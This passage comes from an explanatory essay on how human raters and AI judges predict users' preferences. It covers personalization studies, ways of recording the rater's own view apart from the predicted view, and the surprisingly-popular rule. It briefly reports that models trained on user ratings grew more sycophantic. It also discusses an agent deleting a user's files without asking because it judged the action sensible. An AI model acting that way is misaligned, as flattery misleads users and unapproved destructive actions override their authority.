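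The researchers also had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 100. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right in 90% of the 120 cases where its certainty was high, with a cutoff of 80, and in 70.3% of the other 871. On OpinionQA, it was right in 80.4% of the high-certainty cases and 60.2% of the rest. Stating certainty didn't improve GPT-4's overall accuracy, which was still about 73% on PRISM. A developer can use the ratings to decide which verdicts to trust, but about seven in eight of the PRISM verdicts fell below the cutoff.

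GPT-4 was sometimes highly certain without having useful information about the person. When the profile listed only religion, GPT-4 was highly certain in 92 PRISM cases and right in 88% of them. Dong and colleagues explain that in many PRISM pairs one response was plainly better, whoever was asking. On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better for everyone, the number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10. In the code review, such a judge might be certain that the programmer would prefer a review that finds the loop error, but uncertain about the tone, which is the part that needs a prediction about him.

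Human outsiders did about as well as GPT-4. Thirty Americans made the same predictions for 300 of the OpinionQA cases, three per case. Their majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. When certainty was high, GPT-4 got 38 of 48 right and the people got 30 of 42, but these are too few cases to show that either was better.

All four models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher. But better models can't make up for a profile that lacks relevant information. For example, a man's age and religion don't show whether he wants a blunt code review. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) adds that a profile may evoke stereotypes about a group, which could move a judge's predictions away from what members of the group think.

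More recent papers report much higher agreement, but often with someone other than the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge matched the majority of nine annotators about 90% of the time when both worked from the same user profile. The annotators were computer science graduate students, so they and the judge could have misread a user in the same way.

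In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators using scoring criteria written for each user favoured the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were easy to tell apart, as the annotators gave the better responses an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The result shows that a judge can apply a user's criteria once someone has written them down, which is a different skill from working out what the user wants.

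A judge can also rate a response as well suited to the user when it is only good in general. *APM* (2026) tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The judge scored a larger model's responses 16–30% higher for personalization than a much smaller model's, though neither model had any information about the user. Scores also rose when the researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well. The personalization scores therefore partly reflected the judge's own general preferences, including a preference for responses that sound personal.

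### Learning from a person's earlier choices

A person's past choices may be better evidence than a profile. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, showed models some of a person's choices and had them predict others. The choices came from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Some judged which response was more helpful, some which was more harmless, and ten did both. Each made 100 judgements per task and could answer "neutral". Afterwards, they watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud.

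For each person and task, the researchers kept 60 judgements for testing and drew one to eight examples from the other 40. Some prompts included the person's explanations, and some included a log of what the person had clicked on and read. The judge first predicted whether the person had a preference and then, if so, which response they preferred.

The researchers tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information:

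| Method | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among the three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Judge with no examples, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with the person's examples, average of all combinations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

On average, the examples added 2.8 points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. In the version the researchers recommend (the last row), the examples added 9.9 and 5.8 points. The researchers picked this version after seeing how all 64 did on the test, so its lead is probably slightly inflated.

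The explanations helped most. The click logs tended to make predictions worse, though they took much less work to collect.

The judge did learn something about individuals, since its average accuracy fell by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness when the researchers swapped in examples from other annotators. But He, Qi and colleagues found no significant advantage over a rule that always guesses a person's most frequent answer. If someone answers "neutral" half the time, that rule is right half the time without using the content of either response. The comparison of relatives with a crude rule about life-saving treatment was similarly disappointing.

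The hardest cases, about a fifth of the total, were those where a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators who had judged the same pair. The judge predicted the person's answer correctly in 36–37% of these cases, compared with 33% for guessing at random among three answers and none for a method that followed the majority.

These annotators gave their own views of conversations they took no part in. PersonaJudge therefore predicts what a rater prefers (O), and a perfect version would reproduce the former teacher's liking for gentle reviews. To predict what the programmer wants (T), a developer would instead have to give the judge examples of the programmer's choices. A record of him picking the shorter answer eight times, for example, would be much more useful than his age.

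### One model in two roles

A judge that wrongly picks the gentle review for the programmer may have projected its own preference or may have misread him. Researchers need both the judge's own choice and its prediction of his for the same pair to tell which, as they do with human raters. The nearest published test seems to be in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), but neither of its two questions is about the model's own view.

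The researchers used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds mark the reply that persuaded them. The researchers matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then judged each reply twice, once as the poster, saying whether the reply had changed their view, and once as an outside observer, predicting whether it had changed the poster's view. In both cases, the correct answer depended on whether the reply had changed the real poster's view.

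When the models answered as the poster, they were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. GPT-5.5 agreed most with the posters' verdicts, with a kappa of only 0.178. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so a developer who checked one AI judge against another would have overestimated the accuracy of both.

All eight models became harder to persuade when they switched from playing the poster to observing. Chen and colleagues had changed only the point of view in the prompt, but the models' predictions about the same person changed too. That alone doesn't show which role is closer to a model's own preferences. The models did share some leanings that the posters lacked, such as favouring replies that stayed close to the original post, while posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new.

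AI judges may project their own preferences onto a user more when the prompt asks what would be good for that person in the long run. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares models acting as delegates, which follow a person's stated preferences, with models acting as trustees, which also weigh the person's long-term interests. When models reasoned about short- and long-term interests, they tended to rely more on their own default biases. Raters probably do the same when answers are harder to check.

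### What models expect people to like

A judge might also be wrong about what people in general like. *Too Good to Be Real?* tested this with 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, websites where readers vote for answers. Four AI judges ranked real answers to the same question, four at a time. They put the answer with the most votes first only 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They seem to have often given several answers the same score, which may explain part of the shortfall. The correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18.

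The researchers also told models to write answers that would get more votes, and the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real websites, answers with emotion and memorable phrasing tended to get more votes, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer.

Votes are an imperfect measure of preference, because an early or widely seen answer can collect votes that a better one misses. Comparing answers to the same question only partly corrects for this. In the study's side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the AI answer to the real one about 60% of the time. A judge that favors careful explanations may therefore predict votes badly but still pick the answer people say they prefer when they see both.

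### Would the user have approved?

AI agents act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or buying goods. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that such agents can't observe a user's true preferences and have to infer them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information. An agent, or an AI judge that supervises it, may have to predict whether the user would approve of an action they haven't mentioned.

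A mistake here can cost more than picking the wrong review. The programmer can ignore a review he dislikes, but he may not be able to recover a file that the agent has deleted. On the other hand, the agent can ask him first. Suppose that answering the question takes him one minute, and an unwanted deletion costs him an hour. If he would approve with probability *p*, then deleting without asking costs him on average

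60 × (1 − p) minutes.

If a mistake takes an hour to undo, the expected time lost by acting on a prediction is less than a minute only if the probability that the prediction is right is above 98.3%. In the test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4's high-certainty predictions were right about 80% of the time for survey answers and 90% for chatbot responses, which wouldn't be nearly enough. If a mistake took only two minutes to undo, any probability above 50% would be enough.

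An agent could also confuse a sensible action with one the user would approve of. Deleting files that no program uses is usually sensible, and a judge asked "is this a good action?" might well say yes. But the user may be keeping those files because he plans to use them next month. To find out whether a judge can tell the difference, researchers would again need the judge's own answer, its prediction of the user's answer, and the user's actual answer.

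The user's verdict may depend on when researchers ask for it. Before the agent acts, he has to imagine the result. Afterwards, he may approve because things happened to turn out well, or because he already trusts the agent. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped to design agents that would represent their preferences. They endorsed the agents' views as their own even where the agents had put them in clearly different terms. If users of other agents do the same, asking for approval afterwards will make an agent look better at predicting their wishes than it is.

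## How can feedback be collected so that the two answers stay separate?

Asking the programmer is the surest way to keep the former teacher's taste out of a label about him. If he isn't available, a developer can tell her more about him, record her own view and her prediction separately, or try to correct the prediction afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these methods much more than others.

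### Asking users to rate their own conversations

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 try to predict ratings from PRISM, in which users rated answers to their own requests. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, who typed requests and saw answers from up to four chatbots. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the chatbot they had scored highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each rater was also the user, so O and T were the same and nobody had to guess what the user would endorse.

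Users differed a lot in which model they preferred. In the American sample, the most popular model would have been a person's first choice only 45% of the time against three others picked at random, so an outsider who always predicted that model would have been wrong more than half the time.

PRISM's participants weren't quite ordinary users, though. The researchers paid them and asked them to spread their conversations across three types, including controversial subjects, so they probably made some requests they would never have made otherwise. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words. This stopped length from distracting raters, but it means the ratings can't show who prefers short or long answers. Asking the user also doesn't guarantee a real preference. In the examples that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, the person who scored replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and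 100 was a PRISM user.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the participants back to try models trained on the PRISM ratings. Each person typed a request and picked the best of four answers without knowing which model had written which:

| Model | How often people picked its answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment learned for each person | 31.8% |
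| Trained on everyone's ratings pooled together | 28.5% |
| Not trained on PRISM | 22.0% |
| Not trained on PRISM, but given a description of the person | 17.7% |

Training on users' ratings helped, but keeping track of who gave each rating added little. After longer conversations, people scored the individually adjusted model only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model trained on pooled ratings. Length explains part of the results, because the trained models wrote longer answers and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. When the researchers allowed for length, the individually adjusted model kept a clear lead over the untrained one, while the pooled model lost much of its lead.

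A developer may not need to ask users about their general wishes often. In 2023, the participants wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave, and 92% of those who returned agreed that it still reflected what they wanted.

### What users say and what they choose

A developer who can reach the programmer still has to choose between asking him to describe what he likes and showing him some reviews to pick from. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 American adults, using choices between lotteries, such as a certain sum or a chance of a larger one.

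Participants first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. With those choices in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. They then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs, with real money at stake. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted:

| What the AI agent knew | New choices it predicted correctly |
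|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to detect departures from the standard theory of rational choice. Two easy choices weren't enough, because one lottery was plainly better and nearly everyone picked it. For the same reason, asking the programmer to choose between a review that finds the loop error and one that misses it would reveal almost nothing about him. He should see two reviews that find the same faults but differ in tone.

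AI-written instructions worked well, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but that people struggle to find the right ones. Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. Their choices worked better for 46% of them, their instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method for the agent to use, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which isn't reliably more than chance.

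Developers should still take account of what users write. The advantage of choices over instructions was three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, whereas a programmer's choices between code reviews may be little help in predicting how he would like a wedding speech. And participants had to describe a general attitude to risk, which is harder than asking for a particular thing, as a programmer does when he asks for the review he wants now to be short and blunt.

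A second experiment also slightly favours people's choices over what they say matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which they would rather have an AI help them answer. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important of four factors. But urgency had almost no relation to their choices, while the effort of writing the reply had a strong one. A rule that weighted the factors by what people said predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights based on behaviour predicted 61.3%.

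Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which is too strong. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they thought the two mattered about equally. The researchers also seem to have tested the behavioural weights on the same comparisons they used to estimate them, which would make the weights look better than they are.

A developer who gives an AI agent both a user's words and the user's choices should also say which takes priority when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Neither source is always the right one to follow. A smoker's purchases predict his next purchase better than his resolutions do, but his resolutions may better reflect what he would endorse on reflection.

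### Telling raters about the user

When the user can't judge the responses, his earlier statements and choices can help someone else judge them. But a detailed description can still leave out what matters. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details, values and statement about how an AI should behave. The model then read the four conversations the person had held and tried to rank them as that person would.

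GPT-4o identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When people scored and ranked the same four conversations, their scores and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o made far more errors than people's inconsistency could explain. Yet its rankings matched the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, so a developer who checked only the totals would have thought that it predicted individual users' favourites well.

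The kind of information seems to matter too. Models that knew only facts such as the person's age, gender and job received an average score of 52 out of 100. Models that also had a summary of the person's earlier conversations and preferences received 59. (The researchers elsewhere describe the differences between these versions as minimal, and even the better one did no better than the model with no description.)

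These tests used language models, and human raters might make better or worse use of the same details. But a detail can only help a model or a person if it is relevant to how the two responses differ. The programmer's earlier choices between reviews would be relevant, but his age wouldn't. When the request already says "short and blunt", extra details probably add little, and they give the rater more to base a stereotype on.

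Users may also object to strangers reading about them. PRISM-X participants rated how acceptable it was for a company to learn their preferences in different ways. Learning from preferences they stated or ratings they gave scored an average of 74 out of 100, while inferring their preferences without asking scored 53. Using chat histories scored in between, and participants thought the histories were useful but felt that using them reduced their control.

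### Storing both answers

Asking a rater both questions takes little work to set up. For each pair of responses, the developer records the rater's own choice, the rater's prediction of the user's choice, and the exact wording of each question. OpenAI's CoVal shows that a large project can collect two rankings from the same person, although neither ranking is a prediction about the user.

Storing the wording lets the developer train one reward model on the labels given on the programmer's behalf and keep the rest for another purpose, which prevents the mixture of labels described earlier.

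The first answer can still influence the second, so half the raters should answer the question about the user first. Some should also answer the same question twice, a few days apart, so the developer knows how much of the difference between O and P is only raters' inconsistency.

Asking for a percentage is better than forcing a choice. Suppose one rater is 95% sure that the user wants the gentle review, because the user wrote that harsh feedback upsets him. Another rater has no idea and says 55%, because she likes gentle reviews herself. If both must choose, they give the same label. With percentages, the developer can see that the second rater knows almost nothing about what the user wants, and that it would be worth asking him.

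The main drawback of asking both questions is the extra time. If the second question takes as long as the first, the same budget covers half as many pairs. A developer could instead ask both questions for a sample of pairs and only the question about the user for the rest. Some of that sample should also include the user's actual choice, because O and P alone can't be used to measure how often raters are right. With 200 such pairs, a developer could estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within about six percentage points. That would be precise enough to notice if a simple rule, such as always predicting the shorter answer, did much better than the raters.

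### Splitting a judgement into parts

Even a perfectly recorded answer to "which would the user prefer?" shouldn't be used to judge whether a review is accurate. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing the question, the raters and the checks separately for each. For example, he would have people who know the subject judge facts, and a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

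Suppose again that the chatbot belongs to the online course whose owners want patient, complete reviews. The developer could divide the work like this:

| Part | Question | Who answers | How to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Given what you know, are these real faults, and does the review miss any?" | Experienced programmers | Run the code |
| Tone | "Which review's tone would this user prefer?" | People who predict users well, with his request in front of them | Ask a sample of users |
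| Company policy | "Which review better fits the course's policy on feedback?" | Raters the company has trained | Compare with labels from the company's staff |

The former teacher might be an excellent judge of the policy but a poor judge of the tone this user wants. Using different people for each part also helps prevent the halo effect that Müller and colleagues described.

Coyne would probably give the company more say over tone. He argues that a chatbot's style is largely its owner's business, though he accepts that raters may know things about customers that the designers don't. His argument seems right for the personality of a chatbot that talks to everybody, but less convincing for one person's code review, since the programmer is the one who has to read it.

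Splitting the judgement doesn't determine how much each part should count. Suppose the programmers find both reviews equally accurate. The gentle review wins 30% of comparisons on tone and 80% on policy, so it scores 0.85 points lower than the blunt one on tone and 1.39 points higher on policy. If tone and policy count equally, the gentle review wins by 0.54 points. The blunt one wins only if tone counts more than about 1.6 times as much as policy.

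Somebody has to choose that weight. Coyne acknowledges the problem but replies that a single combined label also contains a weighting, which nobody has chosen openly. He suggests asking whether each conflict should be resolved by the designers, by the evidence or by a representative group. This at least makes the company say so when it is overruling the user.

Coyne's argument is philosophical and he ran no experiment, but he cites work by Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which labels for separate qualities gave better results than overall judgements. He admits that several sets of raters and models cost more than one, and that at some point the extra cost will outweigh the benefit.

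### Subtracting the rater's own view

If a developer knows how much weight raters give to their own taste, it can try to remove that weight afterwards. Rearranging the formula for projection, P = wO + (1 − w)E, gives

E = (P − wO) / (1 − w).

The former teacher's own favourite level of gentleness is 8, and she predicts that the programmer wants a 5. If her weight is 0.4, the corrected estimate is

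(5 − 0.4 × 8) / (1 − 0.4) = 3,

which is what his request suggested. Corrections like this could rescue a team whose members all lean the same way. In the earlier example of 25 raters with an average favourite of 7, the team's average pointed to the wrong review 60% of the time. With the right correction, this falls to about 1%.

The correction also magnifies random errors, because dividing by 0.6 is the same as multiplying by 1.67. If she misreads the scale and predicts 6 instead of 5, the corrected estimate rises from 3 to 4.67. The developer would need about 2.8 times as many raters to bring the random error back to its original level. Some corrected answers are impossible. If she had predicted 2, the formula would return −2 on a scale that starts at 0.

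A larger difficulty is that raters don't all have the same weight. Suppose three raters share a favourite of 8 and all read the request correctly as a 3, but they project to different degrees. The developer corrects all three with a weight of 0.4:

| Rater's real weight | Prediction | Error before correction | Corrected estimate | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 1.33 | −1.67 |
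| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 4.67 | 1.67 |

The correction makes the most careful rater's answers worse, as it would for anyone whose real weight is below 0.25. He and colleagues found that the weight also changes with the question, so a single figure for all raters and requests would often be wrong.

Estimating the weight also requires extra ratings on a numerical scale, because a choice between two reviews doesn't show how far a prediction has moved. When the request contains little information, removing the rater's own view completely can discard useful evidence.

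If the developer has users' actual answers for a sample, it can avoid most of these problems by fitting a formula that predicts T from O and P, then applying it to the remaining pairs. The formula will give raters' own views a negative weight if raters project too much, and a positive weight if those views contain useful evidence that raters neglected. The sample has to resemble the rest of the data, and the formula is still only an average over raters.

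### Answers that are more popular than expected

Predictions about other raters can also be useful. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no knew they were in the minority.

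Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than was predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 60% would say yes if it weren't and 90% would if it were. People who don't know whether it is the capital will predict a figure between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so fewer people said yes than predicted, and the method selects "no".

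The same rule can overturn a majority of raters. If 60% choose answer A but raters expected 75% to choose it, B wins, because 40% chose B and raters expected only 25% to do so.

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, which left the rule little room to differ from the majority vote. The rule helped with art professionals' judgements because most of them assumed an unfamiliar work was cheap. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time.

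An earlier proposal by Dražen Prelec, from 2004, uses the same idea to reward honest answers. Under his Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and their own answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. In the example, taking 75% and 25% as the averages, A earns −0.22 points and B earns 0.47.

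Honest answers earn more points on average because, as Dawes argued, a person's own view is evidence about other people's. The rater in the earlier example knows nothing about how popular gentle reviews are. Because she likes them, she expects 2/3 of raters to like them. She also expects those raters to predict 2/3, and the remaining third, who like blunt reviews, to predict 1/3. The average prediction would be 5/9, or 56%, which is lower than the 67% she expects. So she should expect her real preference to be surprisingly popular, and she would lose points on average by claiming the other one.

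In matters of taste, the surprisingly popular answer is not necessarily the right one. If 60% of users prefer short answers and people expected 75%, long answers are more popular than expected, but short ones still please more users. The surprise shows only that people misjudged how common the preference was. For the Philadelphia question, by contrast, the surprise suggests that the minority knew something the majority didn't. *Bayesian Truth Serum*, an MIT laboratory's web page, lists artistic judgements among the method's uses, but the art test in the 2017 paper was about market prices, which have a correct answer.

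"What does this user want?" also has a correct answer, so the rule may suit principal-directed judgements better than own-view ones. Suppose 60% of raters say the programmer would prefer the gentle review, but raters expected 75% to say so. The other 40% may have noticed "short and blunt" in the request and guessed that many colleagues would overlook it. The rule would then pick the blunt review, while a majority vote would pick the gentle one. But if every rater misreads the request, both the rule and the vote fail, because nobody's answer contains the missing information. The rule also needs many raters for each pair, and preference datasets often have three to five.

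The truth serum also has limits. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses it as a reward in training language models, cites Prelec's work to note that the reward for honesty weakens when everybody already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one rater may pick the gentle review because she likes it and another because she thinks the user would. The serum therefore works best when the developer has already separated the two questions. Even then, it rewards raters for reporting what they really think, and they may be sincerely mistaken about the user.

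### When raters shouldn't defer

One could object that raters shouldn't always favour what users want. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to make an email to his tenant more frightening, and one draft falsely claims that the police will remove her tomorrow. A rater may correctly judge that the landlord would prefer that draft, but a chatbot trained on the rater's label would learn to help people threaten others.

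Kirk and colleagues raised a similar worry about the PRISM ratings, that people's preferences can conflict with other people's interests, or with their own if they are short-sighted or lack information. In a later example, PRISM-X found that people rated conversations 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale, with length and other traits held constant. The models trained on users' ratings had also become more sycophantic. These were users' own judgements, so better predictions of what users want wouldn't have helped.

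The objection is a good reason to consider more than the user's wishes, but it isn't a reason for raters to misreport them. If the rater records that the landlord would prefer a polite email because she dislikes the threat, the developer learns something false about landlords and can't tell her moral objection from an ordinary mistake. She should record that he would prefer the threatening draft, and somebody should answer a separate question about whether the chatbot ought to write it.

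If the developer adds the scores for the two answers together, a strong enough preference can outweigh any harm. A threatening draft that leads by 3 points on the landlord's wishes and trails by 2 on harm to others would still win by 1. Rejecting drafts that fail the harm check before comparing the rest avoids this. But every false alarm then removes a draft the user was entitled to, however much he wanted it.

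Who should answer the question about harm depends on what is in dispute. Someone who knows housing law should judge whether the police can remove the tenant tomorrow. How harsh a landlord's email can be before most people would find it unacceptable is a question about the community's standards. Coyne also sees a case for leaving some decisions to the developer, because the developer then remains clearly responsible for the harm its chatbot does.

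Harm to the user himself is harder to handle, because a developer can too easily call any unwelcome preference harmful. A programmer who wants a blunt review hurts nobody, even if the former teacher thinks kindness would do him good. If she believes he is missing something important, such as the hole in his database code, she can flag it separately. The chatbot can then mention it in one blunt line and let him decide what to do.
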